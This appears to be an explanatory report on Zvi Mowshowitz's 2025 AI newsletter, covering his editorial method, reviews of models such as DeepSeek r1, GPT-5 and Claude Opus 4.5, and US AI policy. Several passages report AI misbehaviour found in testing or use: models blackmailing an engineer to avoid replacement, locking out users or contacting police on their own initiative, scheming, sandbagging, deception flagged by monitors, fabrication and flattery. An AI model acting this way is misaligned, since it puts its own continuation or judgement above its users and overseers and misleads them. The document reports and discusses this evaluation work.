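# Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI roundups in 2025

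## How a weekly issue was put together

Zvi Mowshowitz is a writer in New York City whose blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is mainly about artificial intelligence. Its main feature is a long weekly post, usually published on Thursday, that covers the past week's AI news, policy and safety arguments. The posts are numbered, with titles like "AI #100". He wrote fifty-two of them in 2025, from AI #97 on 2 January to AI #148 in Christmas week.

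Mowshowitz tells new readers on the blog's description page that he usually publishes five posts a week, one of which is the AI roundup. The others include roundups on housing, education, medicine and fertility, and companion posts that each cover one subject too large for the weekly issue. Everything is free, and readers who pay get nothing extra.

Mowshowitz came to AI from mathematics, trading, economics and game design, according to *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and he was already known for digesting COVID news quickly. The AI series began in February 2023, when Microsoft's new chatbot for its search engine Bing, known as Sydney, started insulting and threatening people. Mowshowitz collected the transcripts in *AI #1* because he had a browser window full of tabs about them. He called himself an amateur, told readers to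 skip around, and said he would include almost nothing more than a week old, little technical material, and no speculation about the path to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Only the first of these limits still applied by AI #100. Headings that lasted, such as "They Took Our Jobs" and "In Other AI News", date from that first issue, as does the phrase "mundane utility", his name for the everyday usefulness of these systems.

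By the autumn of 2025, Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, was introducing Mowshowitz's *Don't Worry About the Vase* as "the essential blog" in the episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* (2025). Timelines are estimates of when AGI or superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) will arrive, and RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. The episode also discussed Mowshowitz's p(doom), the probability he gives to advanced AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, recommends him to listeners whether or not they share his views, because he is so well informed. Podcast hosts tend to praise their guests, so it counts for more that other people who write about AI used his work. For example, *China's DeepSeek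 Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts, drew on his summary when it compared a new Chinese model with its American rivals.

### AI #100, heading by heading

That model, DeepSeek's r1, was also the main news in "AI #100: Meet the New Boss", which came out on 23 January 2025, three days after Donald Trump's inauguration. The issue runs to about 117,000 characters, or some 19,500 words, and takes well over an hour to read at an ordinary speed.

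A weekly issue opens with a few paragraphs for people who will read nothing else. In *AI #100*, Mowshowitz (2025) told them that if they read about one thing that week, it should be r1, a reasoning model he was already using first for a large share of his own questions. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recounts that OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. r1 is also open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them. The introduction also lists what the issue leaves out, including a paper on alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend) that Mowshowitz had no time for.

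Then comes a table of contents with 25 entries, each followed by a short gloss that is usually a joke. By his own account he puts the most important entries in bold. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Headings in AI #100 |
|---|---|
| Practical uses and failures | Language Models Offer Mundane Utility; Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility; Huh, Upgrades; Additional Notes on r1; Fun With Media Generation; We Tested Older LLMs and Are Framing It As a Failure; Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon |
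| Jobs | They Took Our Jobs |
| News | Get Involved; Introducing; We Had a Deal; In Other AI News |
| Speculation | Whistling in the Dark; Quiet Speculations; Suchir's Last Post; Modeling Lower Bound Economic Growth From AI |
| Regulation | The Quest for Sane Regulations |
| Rhetoric and opinion | The Week in Audio; Rhetorical Innovation; Cry Havoc; People Strongly Dislike AI; People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone; Other People Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone |
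| Alignment | Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult |
| Jokes | The Lighter Side |

Mowshowitz deliberately puts tips on using chatbots first and catastrophic risks near the end. On the description page, he says he hopes readers who come for the tips will stay for the discussion of the risks.

The first two headings form a pair. Under one, a homeowner affected by the California wildfires runs every document from an insurer through a chatbot before signing, and finds that the fast payment option includes a waiver of the right to sue. Under the other, Apple suspends its AI summaries of news notifications, which one user estimated were completely wrong 30% of the time. Mowshowitz responds that unreliable summaries are worse than none.

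Mowshowitz sometimes checked the claims he covered. A research team had built a history test and reported that the best model it tried, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, supposedly not much better than guessing. Mowshowitz passed on the writer Gwern's objection that guessing would have scored 25%, and listed the models tested, all of which were behind the frontier. He then asked three AI systems a sample question from the test, on whether "leasing" existed in a polity called Funan II between 540 and 640 CE. None could answer with any confidence. The official explanation relied on one inscription about land given to a temple, which he considered weak evidence. These were good checks, but he also passed on a guess by the chatbot Claude that an ideal historian would get only 60% to 65%, which is much weaker evidence.

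On jobs, Mowshowitz disputed a median estimate by the economists Philippe Aghion, Simon Bunel and Xavier Jaravel that AI would add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. He replied that existing tools should guarantee more than one point, but gave no calculation in the issue. He included a section called "Whistling in the Dark" because so many people had begun announcing that AGI was close that he wanted a separate place for their claims. The next section, "Quiet Speculations", opens with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling everyone to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

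Under the alignment heading, Mowshowitz objected sharply to one of the researcher Joshua Clymer's suggestions for ruling out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Clymer suggested that developers could train the model further until the behaviour went away. Mowshowitz thought this was how you get everyone killed. He argued that if a model hides anything from you, you should stop and not go on with that model at all. Elsewhere in the issue, he gave a few paragraphs each to Trump's first executive orders and to a full-page newspaper-style appeal by the company Scale AI to "win on AI". He liked the appeal's first four policy proposals but called its language of war shameful.

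### One item from start to finish

"We Had a Deal" shows the usual procedure in full. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems that the research group Epoch AI assembled to test AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 25% on it, which impressed many people. A month later, contributors and the public learned how closely OpenAI was involved in FrontierMath.

Mowshowitz began by saying that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that Epoch, bound by a confidentiality agreement, had not disclosed this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3. He then printed a statement that Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu had given him directly. Besiroglu apologised and said that OpenAI owned all 300 problems and had received about 200 of them in early December. Epoch would choose 50 of the remaining 100 as a holdout set, and OpenAI would see the questions in that set but not the solutions.

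In his first response, Mowshowitz wrote that a holdout made the arrangement much better than full access, but that a company that can run most of a test whenever it likes still has an advantage over competitors who have to ask Epoch.

Next he presented other people's reactions, roughly from the angriest to the calmest. Besiroglu had mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Mikhail Samin offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse to put it in writing. A commenter called Plex pointed out that the promise did not address the main worry, since a lab can use a test to guide development without training on it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the o3 demonstration rigged, and Mowshowitz included Marcus's later clarification that competitors could take the test. But Daniel Litt, who had written one of the problems, did not feel misled. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who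 has long written about AI risk, suggested that OpenAI might benefit from burying complications in its results, because supporters would believe the results and sceptics would dismiss the complications.

Mowshowitz thought that too clever. His verdict was that OpenAI had acted from habit. It kept its deals with all data suppliers confidential, nobody there noticed that this one was different, and Epoch did not bargain hard enough. He added that OpenAI had been careless about accuracy before, in the system card for o1. (A system card, or model card, is the developer's report on a model's tests, safety findings and known faults.)

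The facts about access are solid, since they come from Epoch, which had reason to play them down. Mowshowitz's verdict on motive has weaker support. He labelled it a "strong supposition", quoted nobody from OpenAI and cited no other supplier's contract. The verdict may well be right, but a reader in a hurry could think it was as well established as the facts about access.

### Companion posts and split issues

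AI #100 has only "additional notes" on r1 because Mowshowitz had published his main post on it, *On DeepSeek's r1*, the day before. That post explains that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct answers and for marking off its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek didn't assess the reasoning itself, apart from checking that the model stuck to one language. The day after the roundup, Mowshowitz published *Stargate AI-1*, about a plan for $500 billion of AI infrastructure with SoftBank as the main funder and OpenAI as the user. In it, he borrowed a comedian's point about paintings, that every detail is there because somebody decided on it, and applied it to the project's timing, backers and name.

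Mowshowitz sometimes moved a subject out of the weekly issue because it was too large, and sometimes because he wanted to wait before judging it. He covered GPT-5 in three companion posts in August. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June, he described it briefly in *AI #120* and put off judgement until more people had used it, which he said was his custom.

Even so, some issues grew too long for a single post. In *AI #121 Part 1*, the week after o3-pro came out, Mowshowitz wrote that he had hit his "soft limit" and was splitting the issue in two. He did not intend to do this regularly, and he promised, "once again", to raise the bar for inclusion. He was also considering a separate post for The OpenAI Files, a collection of documents. Ten weeks later, he split the issue again. *AI #131 Part 1* has 21 headings, compared with 25 in all of *AI #100*. It has new headings for AI agents that operate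 a web browser, users whose chatbots feed their delusions, and a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

Both times he divided the issue mostly along its usual order, so policy disputes and alignment went into the second part, published a day later. He tells readers on the description page that he hopes they will stay for the material on catastrophic risk, but in a split week they had to open a second post to reach it.

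### Errors, length and the plan for 2026

Mowshowitz can generally write a post in about three hours if he already knows what he wants to say. He acknowledges that working this quickly means he cannot fully check everything, that corrections after publication are common, and that people who want the most accurate text should read the website instead of the email. He also condenses and tidies quotations, typically without marking the changes. He advises checking the original where it matters, which includes any use of the roundups as a record of who said what.

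Corrections to AI #100 appeared both in the text and in the comments. Mowshowitz softened a claim about poor returns at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz after someone sent him a good counterargument, and he noted the edit in the text. He also reported that Reddit had begun "heaven banning", which means moving trolls to a fake version of a site where bots admire them. A reader pointed out in the comments that the X user he had linked to made it up.

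Much of the issue consists of posts on X, and the same people appear repeatedly. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, appears under seven of the 25 headings, on subjects from job losses to executive orders. Mowshowitz disagrees with Roon often enough that this isn't deference, but relying on the same circle skews the issue toward what people at the labs and their critics were saying to each other.

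At the end of December 2025, Mowshowitz complained that growth in views had stagnated after years of strong increases and that important things ended up buried. He acknowledged that the amount of material could be overwhelming. As an example of what got lost, he said he never finished a planned review of *Open Socrates*, a book that warns against living life fifteen minutes at a time, because other things kept coming up. For 2026 he intended to publish fewer words, let minor matters drop, skip days more readily and put more work into lasting reference pieces.

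By late January, in *AI #153*, Mowshowitz was postponing topics to later weeks and had companion posts scheduled for the next three working days. In April he published on twelve consecutive weekdays, from the 9th to the 24th, though his posts may have been shorter by then. The run included three-part reviews of two Anthropic models, and one weekly roundup came out a day late because he had given its slot to a podcast interview with the head of Nvidia.

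## How he reviewed new models, from DeepSeek r1 to Gemini 3

The companion posts on GPT-5 show most clearly how Mowshowitz reviewed a major model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August. The following Monday he went through OpenAI's own documents, on Tuesday he collected other people's reactions, and on Wednesday he gave his conclusions. A fourth post, on 18 August, discussed what the reception meant.

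### GPT-5 in four posts

GPT-5 was several models under one name. In ChatGPT, a router sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model, and subscribers on the $200 plan could also choose a Pro version that worked for longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* matches most of the new models to the old ones they replaced. By Wednesday, Mowshowitz had a verdict on each of the main options:

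| New option | What it replaced | Mowshowitz's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (fast) | GPT-4o | Not much better, apart from its personality and less flattery |
| GPT-5 Thinking | o3 | A substantial upgrade, mainly because it invented fewer facts |
| GPT-5 Pro | o3 Pro | A substantial upgrade |
| Automatic routing | Choosing from a menu | A poor product for anyone who pays |

In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz started with the system card, looking for faults and for tests that OpenAI hadn't run. OpenAI said an automated monitor had flagged deception in 2.1% of the reasoning model's responses, compared with 4.8% for o3. OpenAI estimated that the monitor caught 84% of real cases and that 81% of its flags were right. Mowshowitz didn't much trust the 2.1% figure from such a monitor. But if the error rates hold for real conversations, the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, and the true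 rate is still about 2%.

He also objected, more convincingly, that training the model on impossible tasks, where the right answer was to admit that it couldn't do them, would probably not make it honest in situations the training didn't cover. He thought OpenAI should have run its tests for catastrophic risks on the Pro version too. He passed on a complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that the company had tested its weaker open-weight models more rigorously than GPT-5. OpenAI had trained a version of those models to be as dangerous as possible in biology, to see how bad the risk could get, but had not done this with GPT-5.

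In *On DeepSeek's r1*, Mowshowitz explained that he treats benchmark scores mostly as upper limits on how good a model is. He gave more weight to an estimate from METR, an independent evaluator that measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about two hours and 17 minutes. The uncertainty range was wide, from one hour to four and a half, but the estimate fitted the existing trend. He was less impressed by an OpenAI employee's boast that GPT-5 was far better than Claude Opus 4.1 at software engineering. Epoch AI measured Opus at 63% on a standard bug-fixing test and GPT-5, on a medium setting, at 59%.

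In the second part of *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz arranged reactions to GPT-5 roughly from positive to negative and tried to keep them in the proportions he had found. The economist Tyler Cowen called it the best learning tool he had. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, also liked it, but found that its router treated one of his test problems as easy about two-thirds of the time. Mowshowitz concluded that many complaints could have come from people using the wrong version.

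This method works well for finding out what heavy users think but is less informative about everyone else. Nearly everyone Mowshowitz quoted had been choosing between reasoning models for months. According to figures Altman released that week, fewer than 1% of free users and only 7% of those on the $20 plan used a reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5.

The third part of *GPT-5s Are Alive* is the most practical. He sorted models by how long a user was willing to wait: Claude Opus 4.1 for brief thought, GPT-5 Thinking for a few minutes, and GPT-5 Pro for questions worth leaving and coming back to. He offered no coding advice of his own, explaining that he had been too busy to code since before Opus 4 came out and had not tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This was a large gap in a review of a model that OpenAI was promoting heavily to programmers.

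### DeepSeek r1 and the $5.5 million figure

When r1 came out in January, Mowshowitz judged it a notch below OpenAI's o1 and further behind the more expensive o1 Pro. He still liked it because he could read its reasoning, which OpenAI hid for o1, and he often found that reasoning more useful than the answer. It also exposed r1's weaknesses. He gave the model a puzzle in which three people each pick a whole number and the smallest number picked by only one person wins. It kept trying different approaches, briefly switched to Chinese, and was still guessing on the third attempt.

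The price impressed him most. OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (word fragments) of o1's output, almost thirty times r1's price of about $2.19. Mowshowitz lowered the ratio to about ten for people who only wanted the final answer, because r1's users also paid for its reasoning. This was a mistake, since OpenAI charged for o1's hidden reasoning too. In a planning test he quoted in the same post, r1 did about as well as an early version of o1 at one twenty-first of the cost, which supports the larger figure.

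Over the weekend of 25 January, DeepSeek's free app reached the top of the iPhone download chart. On Monday, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 16.91% of its value. People said that China had caught up, or that AI no longer needed so many chips, and many cited a training cost of $5.5 million.

That number comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It is for v3, the ordinary language model that DeepSeek later trained further to make r1. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It later published the same calculation for the extra training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

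| Training stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| v3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| v3: handling longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| v3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **v3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| r1-Zero, an experimental forerunner | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing example data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| r1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Added for r1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

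DeepSeek said openly that v3's $5.5 million total left out earlier research and trial runs. Mowshowitz added in *DeepSeek Lemon, It’s Wednesday* that it also left out the staff, the data and the further training that produced r1. DeepSeek had built its own cluster instead of renting chips, and the cluster cost far more than that total. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that running the company for a year cost closer to $500 million, or even more than $1 billion.

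Mowshowitz believed that the v3 training run had cost $5.5 million, and he considered that impressive. He was right that people were misusing the figure by comparing it with the whole budget of an American lab. But one of the costs he listed as left out, the step from v3 to r1, added only about 5%, so the two models' training runs together cost less than $6 million.

His main reason for telling readers not to panic was that cheaper methods make chips more valuable. American labs could copy DeepSeek's techniques and use them with far more computing power. In *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, he also praised an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for explaining why v3 and r1 were roughly what existing trends in cost and ability would predict.

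He attributed the market fall mostly to mood. r1 had been out for a week and v3's cost had been public for a month, so the only real news was that the app was popular. He bought more Nvidia shares. The timing supports him but also fits other explanations, such as the suggestion by Roon, an OpenAI employee, that traders now expected harsher limits on Nvidia's foreign sales.

Mowshowitz was calm about the competition but worried about DeepSeek's goal of building AGI and releasing it as an open-weight model. Nobody can withdraw such a model after its release, and he found no sign that DeepSeek had a plan for making this go well.

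### How far behind were the Chinese labs?

In May, DeepSeek released r1-0528, an improved version of r1, and few people noticed. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had argued that DeepSeek's next reasoning model would reveal little about the company's future, because it would probably be built on a similar base model. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, Mowshowitz stood by his earlier reply that it would reveal a lot, including how far behind DeepSeek was.

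The next release got even less attention. In August, in *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment*, Mowshowitz asked what it meant if a lab claimed a strong coding score for a model and almost nobody tried it. He quoted a news report that DeepSeek had delayed its next big model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, as the authorities had encouraged it to do. He accepted this as a partial excuse. The failure also makes DeepSeek's slow year harder to interpret, because the delay could have had more to do with the chips than with the lab.

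By the end of December, he put DeepSeek about eight months behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without giving a calculation. In January he had correctly predicted that r1's success would not continue at the same pace, but he had also fully expected DeepSeek to release a v4 and an r2 during 2025 that would far surpass v3 and r1. It released neither that year. DeepSeek ended the year with v3.2, which his *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* describes as good for an open model but behind the frontier and worse in use than on benchmarks. Willison dates v4 to April 2026.

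Other labs filled some of the gap. Mowshowitz found Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, unusually impressive. He called Llama 4, which Meta released in April, a total dud. Meta had until then been the leading American developer of open-weight models, and to catch up it offered individual researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Mowshowitz was glad that Meta was struggling, because he found its plans for AI dystopian.

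Measurements from late 2026 suggest a smaller lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity. Both measurements came about a year after Mowshowitz's estimate, so they don't show that he was wrong about DeepSeek in 2025, and benchmarks may overstate how good Chinese models are, as he thought they did with v3.2. But he had warned in January 2025 that tighter export controls could leave DeepSeek far behind, and by Raschka's measure the best Chinese lab was still close nearly two years later.

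### Claude 4 and the value of bad news

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May with a system card that reported alarming results. In one test, Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented company. It had access to emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In 84% of runs it tried to blackmail the engineer, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. In other tests, researchers gave it control of a computer and told it to act boldly. It sometimes locked users out or emailed journalists and the police about apparent crimes. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed so readily.

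Some people responded by attacking Anthropic. Mowshowitz thought the criticism was misguided, because Anthropic had looked for bad behaviour more thoroughly than its competitors, and attacking it for publishing the results would teach every lab to look less. He had applied the same standard to DeepSeek in January, when he thanked it for describing the methods that failed while it was developing r1.

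Anthropic supplied good evidence for his view a month later, when it ran similar blackmail tests on 16 models from several developers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in everyday use. But the other developers' models were clearly capable of such behaviour, and those developers had not reported it.

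Faults like these often mattered more to Mowshowitz than benchmark scores, and benchmarks of mathematics and coding could not have revealed them. He thought that o3 put OpenAI clearly ahead in reasoning when it came out in April, but he called it a "lying liar" because it made so many things up. Later that month, an update made GPT-4o flatter users so absurdly that OpenAI had to return to an earlier version, which he still considered far too flattering, and dangerous for some users. In July, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

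### Did Washington misread GPT-5?

Mowshowitz judged GPT-5 good but not great, and thought OpenAI had oversold it. The night before the launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star. The presentation included charts with bars of the wrong height and a demo game with a bug that let players jump forever in mid-air. The router broke for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o without warning, then brought it back for paying users after they protested. It first limited subscribers on the $20 plan to 200 reasoning messages a week, then raised the limit to 3,000. Fortune's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025) covered the anger over the router.

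The forecaster Peter Wildeford also blamed high expectations. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, he argued that OpenAI had built the model more for everyday users than for experts.

Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* on 18 August that the forces that had made people overrate r1 were now making them underrate GPT-5. r1 had come with a polished free app in January, which showed many people a reasoning model for the first time. Many people tried the fast version of GPT-5 in August and judged the whole release by it. r1 had also seemed cheaper than it was, while people assumed that GPT-5 had taken far more computing power than it had. GPT-5's name led them to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although OpenAI had already released much of the improvement as o1 and o3. He warned that people in Washington were deciding that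 GPT-5 had failed and that AGI was no longer a concern.

He was right that progress had not stopped. METR's result was on trend, Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* made a similar case, and within four months he described Claude Opus 4.5 as a large practical leap. Some of his readers were unconvinced in August. One accepted that models had progressed but remained underwhelmed, partly because people still complained that models added and deleted code at random in large software projects.

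There is much less evidence about Washington. Mowshowitz quoted Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, saying that many people there who barely used AI were asking what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. He also quoted a sentence in the *Financial Times* in which unnamed analysts said that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to making American chips and models dominant. He did not name any official who had changed their mind. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said he was repeating what he had said since joining the administration.

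There is even less evidence that GPT-5 changed policy. In August, Mowshowitz wrote that the administration had set its policy on chip sales months earlier, and that GPT-5 was only its latest talking point and "changes nothing". In December he wrote that the release had plausibly done great harm, including to export controls, but he did not identify a decision it had changed. His August account is more convincing. GPT-5 gave officials a convenient argument for what they already wanted to do, and it may have made them harder to persuade.

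### Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5

In March, Mowshowitz called Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the best model available, though he later thought updates had made it worse. Google took the lead again on 18 November with Gemini 3 Pro. He considered it a great model and the best for raw intelligence, and recommended it as a teacher and for questions with known answers. He also called it "a vast intelligence with no spine" and said it had severe alignment problems.

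Other people's tests help explain why. Of the models Artificial Analysis had tested, Gemini 3 Pro answered the most factual questions correctly. But when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining to answer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy found that it denied the year was 2025 and accused him of faking the evidence, until he turned on its web search.

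Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Gemini 3 Pro. Mowshowitz soon considered it clearly the best model overall and used it for most things, including coding, which he had taken up since reviewing GPT-5. The policy writer Dean Ball more or less called it AGI, but Mowshowitz did not go that far.

He based his preference mainly on daily use, where a model that invents answers wastes its user's time and loses their trust, however intelligent it is. He also already liked Claude. He had made Claude Sonnet 4.5 his main model at the end of September, and in August he had preferred Claude for conversation even though he thought OpenAI had the best reasoning models.

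## How he judged AI policy in Washington and the states

In February 2025, France hosted the third in a series of international summits on AI. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, had ended with a declaration that AI carried risks and that governments would develop policies to deal with them. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the closing statement left out catastrophic risks. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Mowshowitz called the statement actively harmful and gave up hope that the summits would lead to international cooperation. Britain and the United States both refused to sign it. He thought Britain had a good reason, because it wanted more in it about national security. By his account, the Americans had insisted on removing the safety language and then objected to the remaining language on inclusion.

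The administration also asked the public what to put in an AI Action Plan. Mowshowitz disliked how far Anthropic's submission sidelined existential risk, but he found its details thoughtful and called it a "least you can do" agenda. In its own submission, OpenAI asked for protection from state AI laws and a ban on Chinese AI infrastructure. It also warned that the AI race was effectively over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American companies couldn't. In *OpenAI #11*, Mowshowitz called that claim absurd, though he thought the legal position behind it was defensible and liked the proposals on power lines and digitising government records. He still held the document's tone against OpenAI, because he thought it showed what kind of company OpenAI was.

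### The AI Action Plan, clause by clause

The White House published the 23-page plan on 23 July. It covers innovation, infrastructure and international policy. Trump signed three executive orders to carry out parts of it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the rest is only proposals, limited to what federal agencies can do.

Mowshowitz went through it in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He used the plan's own headings, condensed the recommendations under each one into a short list, and then gave his opinion of them. He tried to ignore the rhetoric and judge only the proposed actions. These are some of the results:

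| Subject | What the plan proposes | Mowshowitz's view |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out how models produce their answers) and control | A research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Pleasantly surprised to find it there at all |
| Testing frontier models | The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, evaluates them for national security risks | Excellent, but would the tests come before release, and what would happen if they found something? |
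| Biosecurity | Institutions with federal research funding use only DNA suppliers that screen their customers | Very helpful and nowhere near sufficient |
| Chip smuggling | Location checks on chips and more enforcement | "Bravo" |
| Electricity | More geothermal and nuclear power, with no mention of wind or solar | A glaring omission |
| Exports to allies | "Full-stack" packages of chips, models and software | Confused, but not especially worrying |

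He also liked the proposals to open up federal scientific data. The administration took that idea further in November with the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to build AI tools for science using federal datasets and national laboratories' computers.

The plan would limit federal contracts to developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Mowshowitz worried that the White House would impose its own idea of neutrality, so he examined the executive order that implements the clause. The order applies only to what the government buys. Developers must not build partisan judgements into a model's answers, but they can comply by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) or its test results. He concluded that procurement would probably not change. The order also requires models to be truthful, and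 its opening section lists "transgenderism" among the ideas it objects to. Mowshowitz relayed the concern that officials could stretch "truthful" to mean agreeing with them. Mackenzie Arnold, who found the order's core language reasonable, said such a reading would be a major overreach.

The clause on state laws worried him more. The plan would steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations while respecting their right to pass "prudent" ones. Mowshowitz supported this if "burdensome" meant laws on algorithmic discrimination or obstacles to building data centres. But officials could also count any law with any cost as burdensome, and Trump had said at the launch event that one state couldn't be allowed to hold the industry up.

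Mowshowitz called America's AI Action Plan "pretty good" because he had expected it to do harm and found that it would help a little. He doubted that this White House would have approved anything much better. Most of his complaints were about weak provisions and omissions, including skilled immigration, which CSET also noticed was missing, and AGI, which the plan never mentions. Anthropic was also pleased with the plan, and in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* it welcomed the safety testing and asked for strict export controls and transparency standards as the next steps.

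### Should he have ignored the rhetoric?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the plan was close to the worst piece of policy work he had seen. It opens by declaring a race for global dominance and promises that winning will bring a golden age. Habryka argued in the comments that a plan with almost no legal force works mainly through its rhetoric, because officials will interpret vague clauses in line with its overall direction and drop any that conflict with it. He then went through the headings and marked most of the important ones as bad. For example, he thought building more chip factories in America would remove a bottleneck that governments might one day need to jointly slow AI down.

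Mowshowitz replied that the rhetoric was terrible but no worse than what the administration had already said, and that it was hard to imagine a better plan from the people in charge. Habryka answered that readers don't normally take "good plan" to mean a terrible plan that could have been worse. After they talked, Mowshowitz conceded that he should have emphasized more how bad the rhetoric and the administration's general direction were, and said he would address this in later posts. Another commenter urged him not to, writing that plenty of people were already arguing about whether Trump was good or bad, and that Mowshowitz was more useful explaining what agencies had to do and how they could do it well.

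That is good advice about how to spend his time, but Habryka read the plan correctly. By December, the administration had turned the plan's vague clause on state funding into an executive order and had approved chip sales to China despite the plan's firm language on export controls. Mowshowitz had been less forgiving of rhetoric in March, when he treated OpenAI's as evidence of what the company would do.

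### Preemption without a framework

An early version of the 2025 budget bill would have preempted most state AI laws for ten years, meaning states could not make or enforce them, with no federal rules to replace them. Mowshowitz thought this moratorium came dangerously close to passing, but its support collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

After Congress rejected preemption again in the autumn, Trump signed an executive order in December. It sets up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and tells agencies to withhold some grants from states whose laws the administration objects to. It also asks officials to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework for Congress to consider.

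Mowshowitz argued that the promised federal framework would contain nothing, because Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already said that existing law protected everything that mattered. Neil Chilson, a technology policy lawyer who supported the order, pointed out that the proposal to Congress would exempt child safety laws. But as the legal researcher Charlie Bullock replied, that exemption doesn't apply to the lawsuits or the grants, the parts of the order that take effect without Congress.

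The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a framework, which Mowshowitz summed up as nothing, plus a request for money. But it contained real proposals. By his own account, these included parental controls, parental consent for users under 13 and federal tests of whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. His better point was that the framework didn't require anyone to act on the test results, and that its transparency rules covered things like which languages a model supports.

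There are serious arguments for Congress to pass a single national standard, but the December order targeted state laws before one existed. Developers can't easily train a different version of a language model for each state, so a large state with strict rules can set policy for people who have no vote there. Keeping up with fifty sets of rules also costs a small company proportionately more than a large one, and several major companies complained of a patchwork of state laws in their submissions for the Action Plan. Mowshowitz noted that the frontier safety rules under discussion wouldn't apply to small companies, but that doesn't answer the complaint about broader laws such as Colorado's, which he also considered bad. He praised Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan, for proposing a serious compromise, and complained that no policymakers had taken it up.

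Mowshowitz expected that the courts would reject much of the order and that the promised framework would never become real. He was at least partly wrong about the framework. The White House published four pages of recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026, which the blogger Tree of Woe describes in *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II*. The recommendations have no force unless Congress enacts them.

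### What New York and California passed

Mowshowitz supported some regulation, and the two state laws he backed were modest. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. In *RTFB*, he explained that the bill was mainly about transparency. It required developers of the most advanced models to write a safety plan, publish it with some redactions, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. He thought the bill insufficient on its own but strongly supported it.

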